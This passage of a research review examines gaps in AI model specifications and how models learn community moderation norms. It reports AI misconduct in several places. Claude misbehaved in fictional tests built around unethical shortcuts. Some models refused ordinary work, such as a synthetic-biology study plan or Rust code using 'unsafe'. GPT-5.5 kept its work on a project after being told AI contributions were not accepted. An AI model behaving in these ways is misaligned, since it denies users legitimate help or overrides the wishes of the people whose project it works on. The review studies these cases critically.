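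Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

To connect disagreement with the written guidance, Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind, where a "failed" answer is one that the majority called non-compliant or ambiguous.

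| | Random requests | Requests on which all twelve models disagreed widely | Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers passed | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five answers failed | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The bottom row is the most informative because it shows that all five models failed more often when they disagreed. A clear and consistent specification should usually allow at least one of five very different answers. In a separate comparison among the OpenAI models, all five failed on 9.7 percent of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7 percent of those with the least.

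Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found, among other faults, that some principles contradicted each other. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, a model should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information. When a researcher asks a risky question, refusing may violate the first principle and answering may violate the second. OpenAI could fix this by stating which principle takes priority.

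Other principles could be read in several ways. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both answers were reasonable but failed the requirement to take an objective point of view. Ranking the principles wouldn't help, because it wouldn't settle what "objective" means when every available answer favors something.

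The judges had trouble too. Any two agreed on 68 to 77 percent of 5,000 answers, compared with about 52 percent if they had flagged answers at random at the same overall rate. *Fleiss' kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one that contained no false statements. One judge accepted it, but another thought that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual.

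All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items for self-defense. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, and the judges passed every answer. Zhang and colleagues consider the answers with suggestions better and conclude that the specification lacks the detail to distinguish them from bare refusals. This resembles a forum whose rules allow both useful and useless advice, although the researchers didn't ask people whether they would find a bare refusal unacceptable.

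The study has other limits. The five OpenAI models differed in size and age, so some of their disagreement probably came from differences in training rather than the text. The study also used deliberately awkward requests, and random pairs of conflicting values are far from what most people ask about. All five models still passed on about three-quarters of the random requests. The study is much better evidence of where the specification has gaps than of how often users run into them.

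### Whether teaching reasons works better than teaching rules

If no document can cover everything, a model might handle the gaps better when it has learned the reasons for the principles. Several experiments in 2026 tested this.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in the fictional tests, which gave it a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model did the right thing. Misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also contained reasoning about ethics and values, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent.

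Training on the conversations about users' dilemmas produced the same improvement as training on the largest set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the conversations looked much less like the tests. By far the most important step in preparing them was having a model compare each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

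These results show that examples of right actions alone teach a model poorly, but they don't isolate the effect of reasons. To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers told the model that wrote them to be honest and open and to respect established norms, so those answers may have been better in other ways too. The experiment also compared reasons with examples, but a developer deciding whether to explain its rules needs a comparison between explained and unexplained rules.

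A smaller experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the two. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on maths problems with boxed final answers. They wanted it to box its answers to all questions, but it boxed only 10.3 percent of its answers on other subjects. When they began each training answer with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", that figure rose to 94.5 percent.

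De la Fuente and Conmy call this sentence the reason for the behavior, but it states a rule without explaining why anyone would want a box. The result therefore supports stating a rule over leaving the model to work it out from examples. Even that is uncertain, because a neutral sentence about the question being one of a larger set raised the figure to 62.5 percent, and they can't explain why.

Their test on animal welfare comes closer to showing whether a model learns reasons. They trained one model on practical advice that gave concern for animals as its reason, and another on similar advice that gave ordinary practical reasons. The first model's answers to new questions showed more concern for animals. This is some evidence that a model learns the reasons in its training text, but the first model's text also contained much more about animal suffering, which could explain the difference.

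In a more direct comparison, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that giving reasons for the same rules made little difference, though the study tested only one fairly small model, trained once on each version. There is therefore good evidence that explanations work better than bare examples, but little that they work better than clearly stated rules.

Reasons help people handle cases a rule doesn't mention. For example, someone who reads in Matplotlib's rewritten guide that easy issues exist to bring in newcomers can work out that an experienced programmer should leave them alone too. A model that has learned to use reasons might do the same, but only if it reads the guide, and coding agents seldom opened the files containing a project's rules.

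### How a specification differs from a forum's guidelines

Developers and forum moderators both rely on readers to know things their documents leave unstated. "Be civil" works on the radio forum because people learned elsewhere what civility is. Similarly, a principle that refers to a polite and friendly person works only if the feedback model has learned what such a person would say.

They differ in what happens when a reader gets something wrong. When HagermanBot revealed that Wikipedia's editors read the guideline on signatures differently, the editors argued about it in public, and anyone who later wanted to know what the guideline required could look up the dispute.

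A model may repeat a misreading in a million private conversations without anyone comparing two of them. Users can complain, but they can't watch the developer decide what a passage means, and correcting the model may have to wait for more training. The people most affected also have little say in the result. Shany notes that Claude's constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and other operators, a clause that users would probably have disputed if they had helped draft it.

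Developers have some advantages too. They can try out a draft rule on 410,000 invented cases before adopting it, which no forum could do. When Bai and colleagues noticed their models becoming too accusatory, they rewrote the principles and saw an improvement, without having to persuade thousands of members. Communities don't always settle their rules by open debate either, as the ban on r/opensource showed.

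Both kinds of document also apply when an agent posts on a forum, but the forum is in a weak position. OpenAI's chain of command lists the company, the developer and the user, but not the forum, so the forum's guidelines have only as much authority as one of those three gives them. A developer could tell its models to respect the rules of any community they enter, but the models would still have to interpret rules written for people.

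### Firm rules and judgement

Anthropic admits that its preference for judgement over rules has drawbacks. Clear rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and to check. Anyone can see whether an answer contains a banned word, but three capable models disagreed about more than a quarter of the answers they assessed under the Model Spec. Firm rules are also harder to argue with. A model that weighs each case will consider a user's explanation of why their case is special, which may be a lie.

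The first argument for judgement is that a firm rule keeps applying in situations nobody foresaw, even when it no longer serves its purpose. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology, apparently because a separate safety filter was too cautious about anything biological. Some models also refused to write ordinary Rust code that uses a standard feature called "unsafe". These refusals may not have come from a written rule, but they are the mistakes one would expect from a rule triggered by words, regardless of what the person is trying to do.

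Anthropic also worries that a model might learn unintended lessons from a rule. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone mentions their feelings, even when this does the person no good, might learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than helping. Kutasov and colleagues' results make this more plausible, since they show that training on one kind of conversation can change behavior in very different situations.

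The choice between a firm rule and judgement depends largely on how bad the worst mistakes are. Suppose a firm rule gives the wrong result for 200 of 10,000 requests, and each mistake does 1 unit of harm, for a total of 200. A model using judgement makes only 50 mistakes, but 5 of them are serious because users have talked it into something dangerous. If each serious mistake does 10 units of harm and the other 45 do 1 each, the total is 95 and judgement is better. If each serious mistake does 1,000, the total is 5,045 and the firm rule is much better. This is a good argument for combining a firm rule about biological weapons with judgement about tone.

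Even a firm rule needs some judgement from whoever applies it. Under the Model Spec, models should avoid giving regulated advice, such as financial advice, without suitable warnings. In the stress test, a user asked for the exact formula a bank uses to assess loans. The model said it had no access to any bank's formula and offered a simplified teaching example. One judge found this acceptable, while another called it financial advice without the required disclaimer. OpenAI could add a sentence about teaching examples, but judges would still have to decide which examples qualify.

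## Whether a model can learn the unwritten part

Training on written principles can't teach a model everything a community expects, but the model can also learn from which comments members vote up, which ones moderators remove and how people argue about those votes and removals. How much it can learn this way depends partly on why those expectations are unwritten.

### What text can carry

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from putting it into words. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could say but don't, because they keep it secret, assume everyone knows it or haven't noticed that it matters. In the 1970s, Collins studied scientists trying to build a new type of laser and found that none had managed it from written sources alone. One difficulty was that an electrical lead had to be short, which some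 people with working lasers didn't know and so couldn't have told others.

A community can write down this kind of knowledge once somebody notices it. For example, the radio forum could add the rule "Don't diagnose a fault you have never seen."

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how, and learning the physics doesn't help because nobody can do the calculations fast enough. Collins saw this as a limit of human brains and bodies, since engineers can build a machine that balances a bicycle. A radio repairer who recognizes a failing transformer by its smell also has somatic knowledge. A model that works only with text can repeat the repairer's description but can't smell the transformer. This limit affects the quality of the model's advice, but few norms about forum behavior depend on somatic knowledge.

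*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic. The cyclist has to know who gives way and what a driver's glance means, and both differ between cities. People learn this by living among others who know it, and it keeps changing. Collins doubted that machines could acquire it unless they took part in society as people do.

A forum should be easier for a model than a street, because members do almost everything there in writing. But the relevant writing is often outside the post. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and other platforms, interviewed 39 moderators and members, and watched moderators' private discussions. On one subreddit, a senior moderator removed the phrase "snitches get stitches". It didn't clearly break a rule, and the person who wrote it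 wasn't planning violence, but the moderator remembered it starting fights. On another, moderators banned someone for a comment that included the words "I'm a real woman". They took it as an attack on trans women only after they saw that the person was active in anti-trans communities.

All 13 communities also had times or places where moderators relaxed the written rules. A Discord server about UFOs prohibited spam and personal attacks, but members sometimes insulted each other for hours in its conflict-resolution channel. Moderators still removed racist slurs there. A model given only the server's rules would presumably delete most of the channel's messages, while one that had also seen the moderators' decisions could learn to allow insults there but still remove racist slurs.

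### Inferring norms from votes

One way to learn unwritten norms is to estimate how members would react to different versions of the same comment. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ValueScope*, did this for 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. They chose six dimensions: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humor, formality and length. The method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites a real comment to different degrees along one dimension, such as from very toxic to very supportive, and tries to keep everything else the same. Automatic filters discard about a third of the rewrites.
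2. A second model scores how far each version goes along that dimension. The researchers trained it on pairs of comments that GPT-4 had compared.
3. A third model predicts how many net upvotes each version would get. The researchers trained a separate one for each subreddit, using real comments, their votes, the title of the post and the time.
4. The researchers subtract the original's two figures from the rewrite's. In their example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted votes from 2 to 5. They therefore credit the extra 0.2 of formality with 3 votes.
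5. They average many such comparisons into a curve of approval against formality. Its peak is the degree of formality that the subreddit likes best.

The curves look sensible. Members of r/askscience preferred serious and supportive comments, while those of r/shittyaskscience, a parody of it, cared less whether comments were supportive. On political subreddits, approval was about the same for formal and neutral comments but dropped steeply for casual ones. Park and colleagues checked such results partly by comparing them with the subreddits' written rules. Agreement with the rules is a good sign that the method works, but it also means that these results reveal little that wasn't already written down.

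The third model correctly picked the higher-scoring of two real comments 73.9 percent of the time. Its predictions for the rewrites are less certain, because nobody voted on those. People who knew the subjects thought 91 percent of the original comments were suitable to post, but only 71 percent of the rewrites. Some rewrites may therefore have faults that members would notice but the model doesn't detect.

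Votes also show what members like rather than what they require, a weakness they share with Goyal and colleagues' study. And the method can find norms only along the dimensions researchers choose. None of the six dimensions would reveal that the radio forum wants advice from people who have repaired radios.

### Learning from decided cases

A community can also give a model its past decisions. The radio forum's moderators might save every post they had discussed, along with their decision on each. When a new post arrived, a program would find the most similar old ones and show them to the model.

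Kim and colleagues found that moderators' past decisions contain information that the official rules leave out. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured how much past decisions help a model that already has the rules. They used pairs of comments from the same Reddit discussion, with only one comment in each pair breaking a rule. For each comment, the model had to name the broken rule or answer that there was none. They first gave the model only the written rules, then added the five most similar past cases from the same subreddit.

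They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. They repeated the test with Facebook's policy on hate speech, which has 41 categories. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
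| Wider set of subreddits | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

A model that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50 percent on the Reddit pairs, so Jev learned very little from the rules alone. With the cases, Jev named the right rule for 62 percent of violations on the six large subreddits, up from 37 percent, and cleared innocent comments about as often as before. The improvement was smaller on the wider set, probably because many of those subreddits had fewer similar cases. Laya barely improved on Reddit, so the benefit of cases depends on the model.

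In another version of the Facebook test, Jev had past cases but no written policy. It did slightly better with arbitrary codes in place of the category names (52.5 percent, compared with 50.9). The names' ordinary meanings seem to have misled it a little, and it could work out from the examples what the categories covered.

Models can also apply what they learn from one community to another. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on moderation records from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network. They found that the models could identify violations in communities and under rules that were not in the training data.

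A library of cases is useful when a community changes its mind, because people can edit the library without retraining the model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built a system with such a library at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. The system reduces a post to its topic, its main claim and its most telling phrases, then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. It gives the post the most common label among those of the 16 that are similar enough.

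The researchers tested the system on posts that set men and women against each other, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change then altered the correct label for a fifth of the posts. The system found an average of 83.9 percent of the posts at each level before the change and 82.8 percent after it. A model trained on the old decisions fell from 76.6 to 65.6 percent. The comparison favors the case library, since people had updated its labels and apparently nobody had retrained the other model. Still, the test shows that such a system can keep up with a new policy as long as somebody relabels the cases. Because the policy was the company's, the test provides little evidence about the norms of a community that governs itself.

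A model could not have learned the radio forum's norm about diagnosing unseen faults from votes or cases while the norm was still passive, meaning that nobody had broken it. The model might still have guessed the norm from the forum's purpose, as a thoughtful newcomer could, but by reasoning about what members want rather than learning from their reactions.

Some researchers would like to replace the principles in constitutional training with cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes their argument, drawn from the common law, that people can often agree on what a model should do in a particular case even when they can't agree on a principle or what it means. At the time of writing, nobody had used this approach to train a language model. Somebody would also have to decide which earlier case a new one resembles, a familiar problem in the common law.

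### How well models apply a community's rules

Early results were mixed. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and asked it to judge 1,000 comments from each, half of which moderators had removed. On the median subreddit, the model agreed with the moderators 63.7 percent of the time. It did best on r/movies (81.5 percent) and worse than chance on r/AskHistorians (41.7 percent) and r/askscience (38.5 percent), where moderators often need to know the subject.

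GPT-3.5 missed about 60 percent of the removed comments on the median subreddit, but moderators had removed 83 percent of the comments it flagged. The 83 percent would be much lower on a real forum. A model with these error rates flags about 8 percent of acceptable comments. If 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments deserve removal, it catches 20 of them and also flags about 78 of the other 950, so only about one flag in five is right.

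The results also depended on the version of GPT-3.5. The March 2023 version caught 63 percent of removed comments, and the June version caught 40 percent. A forum that relied on the model would have become much more lenient that summer without any member deciding it should.

A study of Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, was more favorable. In *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) had six open models check more than 50,000 posts against the servers' rules, and experts considered the results reliable and useful. But the posts came from public timelines, where moderators had presumably let them stand, so the study did not test whether the models could reproduce moderators' removals.

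More recent models still make many errors when applying local rules. In the results that Mazzoni and Failla give for comparison, GPT-5.2 scored at most 57.7 percent on the wider set of Reddit pairs, only about 8 points better than never flagging anything. That small margin suggests that general ability doesn't make up for missing local knowledge, although GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models. Its score isn't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's 63.7 percent, because GPT-5.2 had to name the broken rule, which is harder than deciding whether to remove a comment.

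Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove, because moderators disagree with each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million decisions from 24 mostly political subreddits that publish their moderation logs. In about one case in seven, one moderator, human or automated, had made a decision that another reversed. Many of these reversals only corrected a bot. For example, AutoModerator deleted a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren" on a list of banned terms. In other cases, one human moderator overruled another, and the one who stepped in had served an average of 51 days longer.

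The researchers gave six language models the rules and a balanced sample of comments. The best, Llama 70B, had an F1 score of 0.61 on comments that human moderators had agreed on and about 0.51 on those they had disagreed on, which is close to guessing. In the disputed cases, the researchers counted the last moderator's decision as correct. A model that failed to predict that decision may have given the same answer as the moderator who was overruled. If competent members would still disagree after talking it over, there is no settled verdict for a model to learn.

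Models can at least leave some doubtful cases to people. On the six large subreddits, Jev reported a confidence of 80 percent or more for 45 percent of its decisions, and 79.5 percent of those were correct, compared with 65.1 percent overall. That would be accurate enough to help moderators sort a queue, but not to let Jev delete posts unsupervised.

### Reddit's Rules Hub and the case against it

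*Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, a system that Reddit announced in August 2026 and is now offering its moderators. It uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rule. Moderators still write the rules, and for each one they choose whether the system sends suspected violations for review, filters them or removes them automatically. They can try a rule on old posts first and read logs of what the system did.

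Moderators from more than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub by then. Reddit made it available to new subreddits and planned to extend it later in the year, but said it wasn't ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities. Rules Hub is eventually supposed to take over AutoModerator's current enforcement work, but not replace AutoModerator itself, according to The Next Web (2026).

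A system that looks for intent is closer to Fuller's view of rules than to Hart's. It should recognize that "entrenched" has nothing to do with a banned subject, and it might recognize that polite, useless advice defeats the purpose of a rule about staying on topic. But it may have little evidence of what a rule was meant to do. Many moderators probably write a rule in one line without recording their reasons, and new subreddits have few past decisions to show what they meant. A model would then have to rely on what similar rules usually mean elsewhere, which should work for "no personal attacks" but not for a rule with a local history.

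Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to using a community's policy as a prompt at all. One of their reasons is that a moderator's instructions rank below those of the company that made the model, so what looks like a firm rule is only one instruction among several. They also predict that communities will start wording their rules to suit the model, and that moderators who no longer apply the rules will lose the knowledge they need to revise them.

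Their broadest objection is that a model "can only look backward". It has learned from how people used words in the past, but a community's language and norms keep changing. Suppose the radio forum has always welcomed links to a parts dealer, and then members discover that the dealer sells counterfeits. If a system like the one at Xiaohongshu finds 16 old cases about such links, all 16 count as votes to allow the next one. Somebody would have to relabel at least nine of them to guarantee a different result.

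Human moderators rely on precedent too, but those who read about the counterfeits can change their minds that afternoon. A model could adjust its decisions as quickly if someone gave it the thread where members discussed the dealer, so the objection applies most strongly to a system that sees only a fixed prompt. The worry about lost knowledge is harder to answer, because people keep the library current by deciding new cases. If the model decides them all, it will eventually be learning from its own decisions.

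Neumann and colleagues don't report an experiment, and nobody yet knows whether moderators who use Rules Hub will lose touch with their communities. They argue that a model can't be held responsible for a removal, so it should only assist people's decisions. Moderators follow this advice when they have Rules Hub send posts to a queue, but not when they let it remove posts automatically. Even then, members can still complain to the moderators who switched it on.

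Abonizio and colleagues found that moderators wanted help finding a poster's history or earlier decisions on similar cases. Many considered guiding well-meaning newcomers the most meaningful part of their work and did not want to automate it.

### Appropriateness, and norms among agents

Collins doubted that a machine could learn what a group knows without living in the group. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) make this seem much more feasible in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They suggest that people decide what to do largely by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. Someone walking into a funeral takes in the setting and behaves to fit it, usually without consulting a rule.

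In this theory, a *convention* is a pattern of behavior that people repeat because of precedent. A *sanction* is anything that expresses approval or disapproval, from a nod to a fine. A behavior is a norm when a society has a general convention of approving of it or disapproving of its opposite. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit. With an implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation, people agree about examples but can't state a common standard.

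If people learn implicit norms by completing patterns, a model that has seen enough of the right patterns should be able to learn them too. Leibo and colleagues point out that language models have already learned that a cleaner may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a stray phone, which researchers in 2016 expected to be hard to teach a machine. But the customs of one forum appear in far less writing than this kind of common sense does. Jev's results with past cases fit the theory fairly well, since it improved when it was shown more of the local pattern. It was still wrong about a third of the time on the six large subreddits and nearly half the time on the other two tests.

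Moltbook, a site where only AI agents post and people watch, seems to offer a direct test of whether machines can have norms of their own. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts by 148,000 agents from the site's first month, which began in late January 2026. They took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts, grouped similar posts within each, and used a language model to judge whether the most typical posts in a group showed a clear norm. They found at least one such group in 130 of the communities.

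Similar posts are weak evidence of a norm. Agents that run on the same few models with similar instructions will write alike even if none of them expects anything of the others. A norm, as defined above, also needs approval or disapproval, and the researchers found some of that too. More than half of all the posts were machine-readable commands for minting a made-up currency. Agents in communities that had nothing to do with the currency wrote 886 posts about it. Of these, 305 were complaints, including that "every other post" was spam. Some came from communities that the commands had never reached.

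These complaints are sanctions, but the agents probably didn't develop the norm on Moltbook. People have complained about spam on forums for decades, and the models learned from those forums. Owners may also have prompted some of the complaints. The agents rarely had the kind of exchange in which people work out a new norm, since about two-thirds of posts got no comments and only 0.5 percent of the discussion went beyond a first reply. Feng and colleagues therefore show that agents can voice a human norm in a new place. A norm that made sense only on Moltbook, and that agents enforced on newcomers, would be better evidence that they can create one.

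### Predicting a norm, following it and helping to set it

A model that could predict the radio forum's verdict on every post might still not act on its predictions. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that a project didn't accept AI contributions, it didn't have to predict the norm, but it kept its work anyway. An agent can also follow a norm without predicting it, as GPT-5.5 did when it ran a project's required tests out of habit. And a model may understand some norms perfectly, such as those about lived experience, but be unable to meet them.

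Predicting a norm is also different from helping to set it. Suppose members are about to vote on whether to allow recordings of faulty radios without any description. A model might correctly predict that 70 percent will vote in favor, but it has no vote itself. Hart raised a related objection to the theory that law is only a prediction of what courts will do. He argued that a judge can't decide a case by predicting their own decision.

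People's right to a say doesn't depend on how accurately they predict the community's verdicts. Someone who joined the forum three months ago may be hopeless at guessing what the others will think, but can still vote and argue, and may persuade them. If accuracy were the qualification, newcomers would have less right to take part than a good statistical model.

Members have reasons to deny the model a vote that don't depend on disliking machines, though denying it one could still be prejudice. Members have to live with the result, and they can leave if they hate it. One person could also run 500 agents and outvote everyone else. A forum could prevent that, perhaps by allowing one agent for each known owner, but it would still have to decide whether an agent has any stake in how people discuss radios. Leibo and colleagues note that membership of a community depends partly on who does the recognizing,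 so members could decide to admit a machine, but they couldn't settle the question just by testing its abilities.

Members of a forum sometimes change their minds while they argue, and the verdict that matters is the one they reach after discussion. Replacing the vote with a model's prediction would be quicker and, by assumption, just as accurate, but the prediction might not account for that discussion. A model could try to predict the outcome of the discussion too. Even if it succeeded, members would not have heard each other's reasons, and they would have no decision of their own to defend or later regret.

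A model can help members set a norm without voting itself. *PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a system in which members vote on whether particular cases should be allowed, regardless of the current policy, then rewrite the policy based on their disagreements. Students used it to work out rules for their course, with the instructor as organizer. *Botender* (2025) applies the same idea to a community's bot. Members propose what the bot should do and review test cases showing how it would behave. A proposal takes effect only once it has enough upvotes. In one group, members learned from the cases that some of them wanted the bot to be direct and others playful, which they could then discuss.
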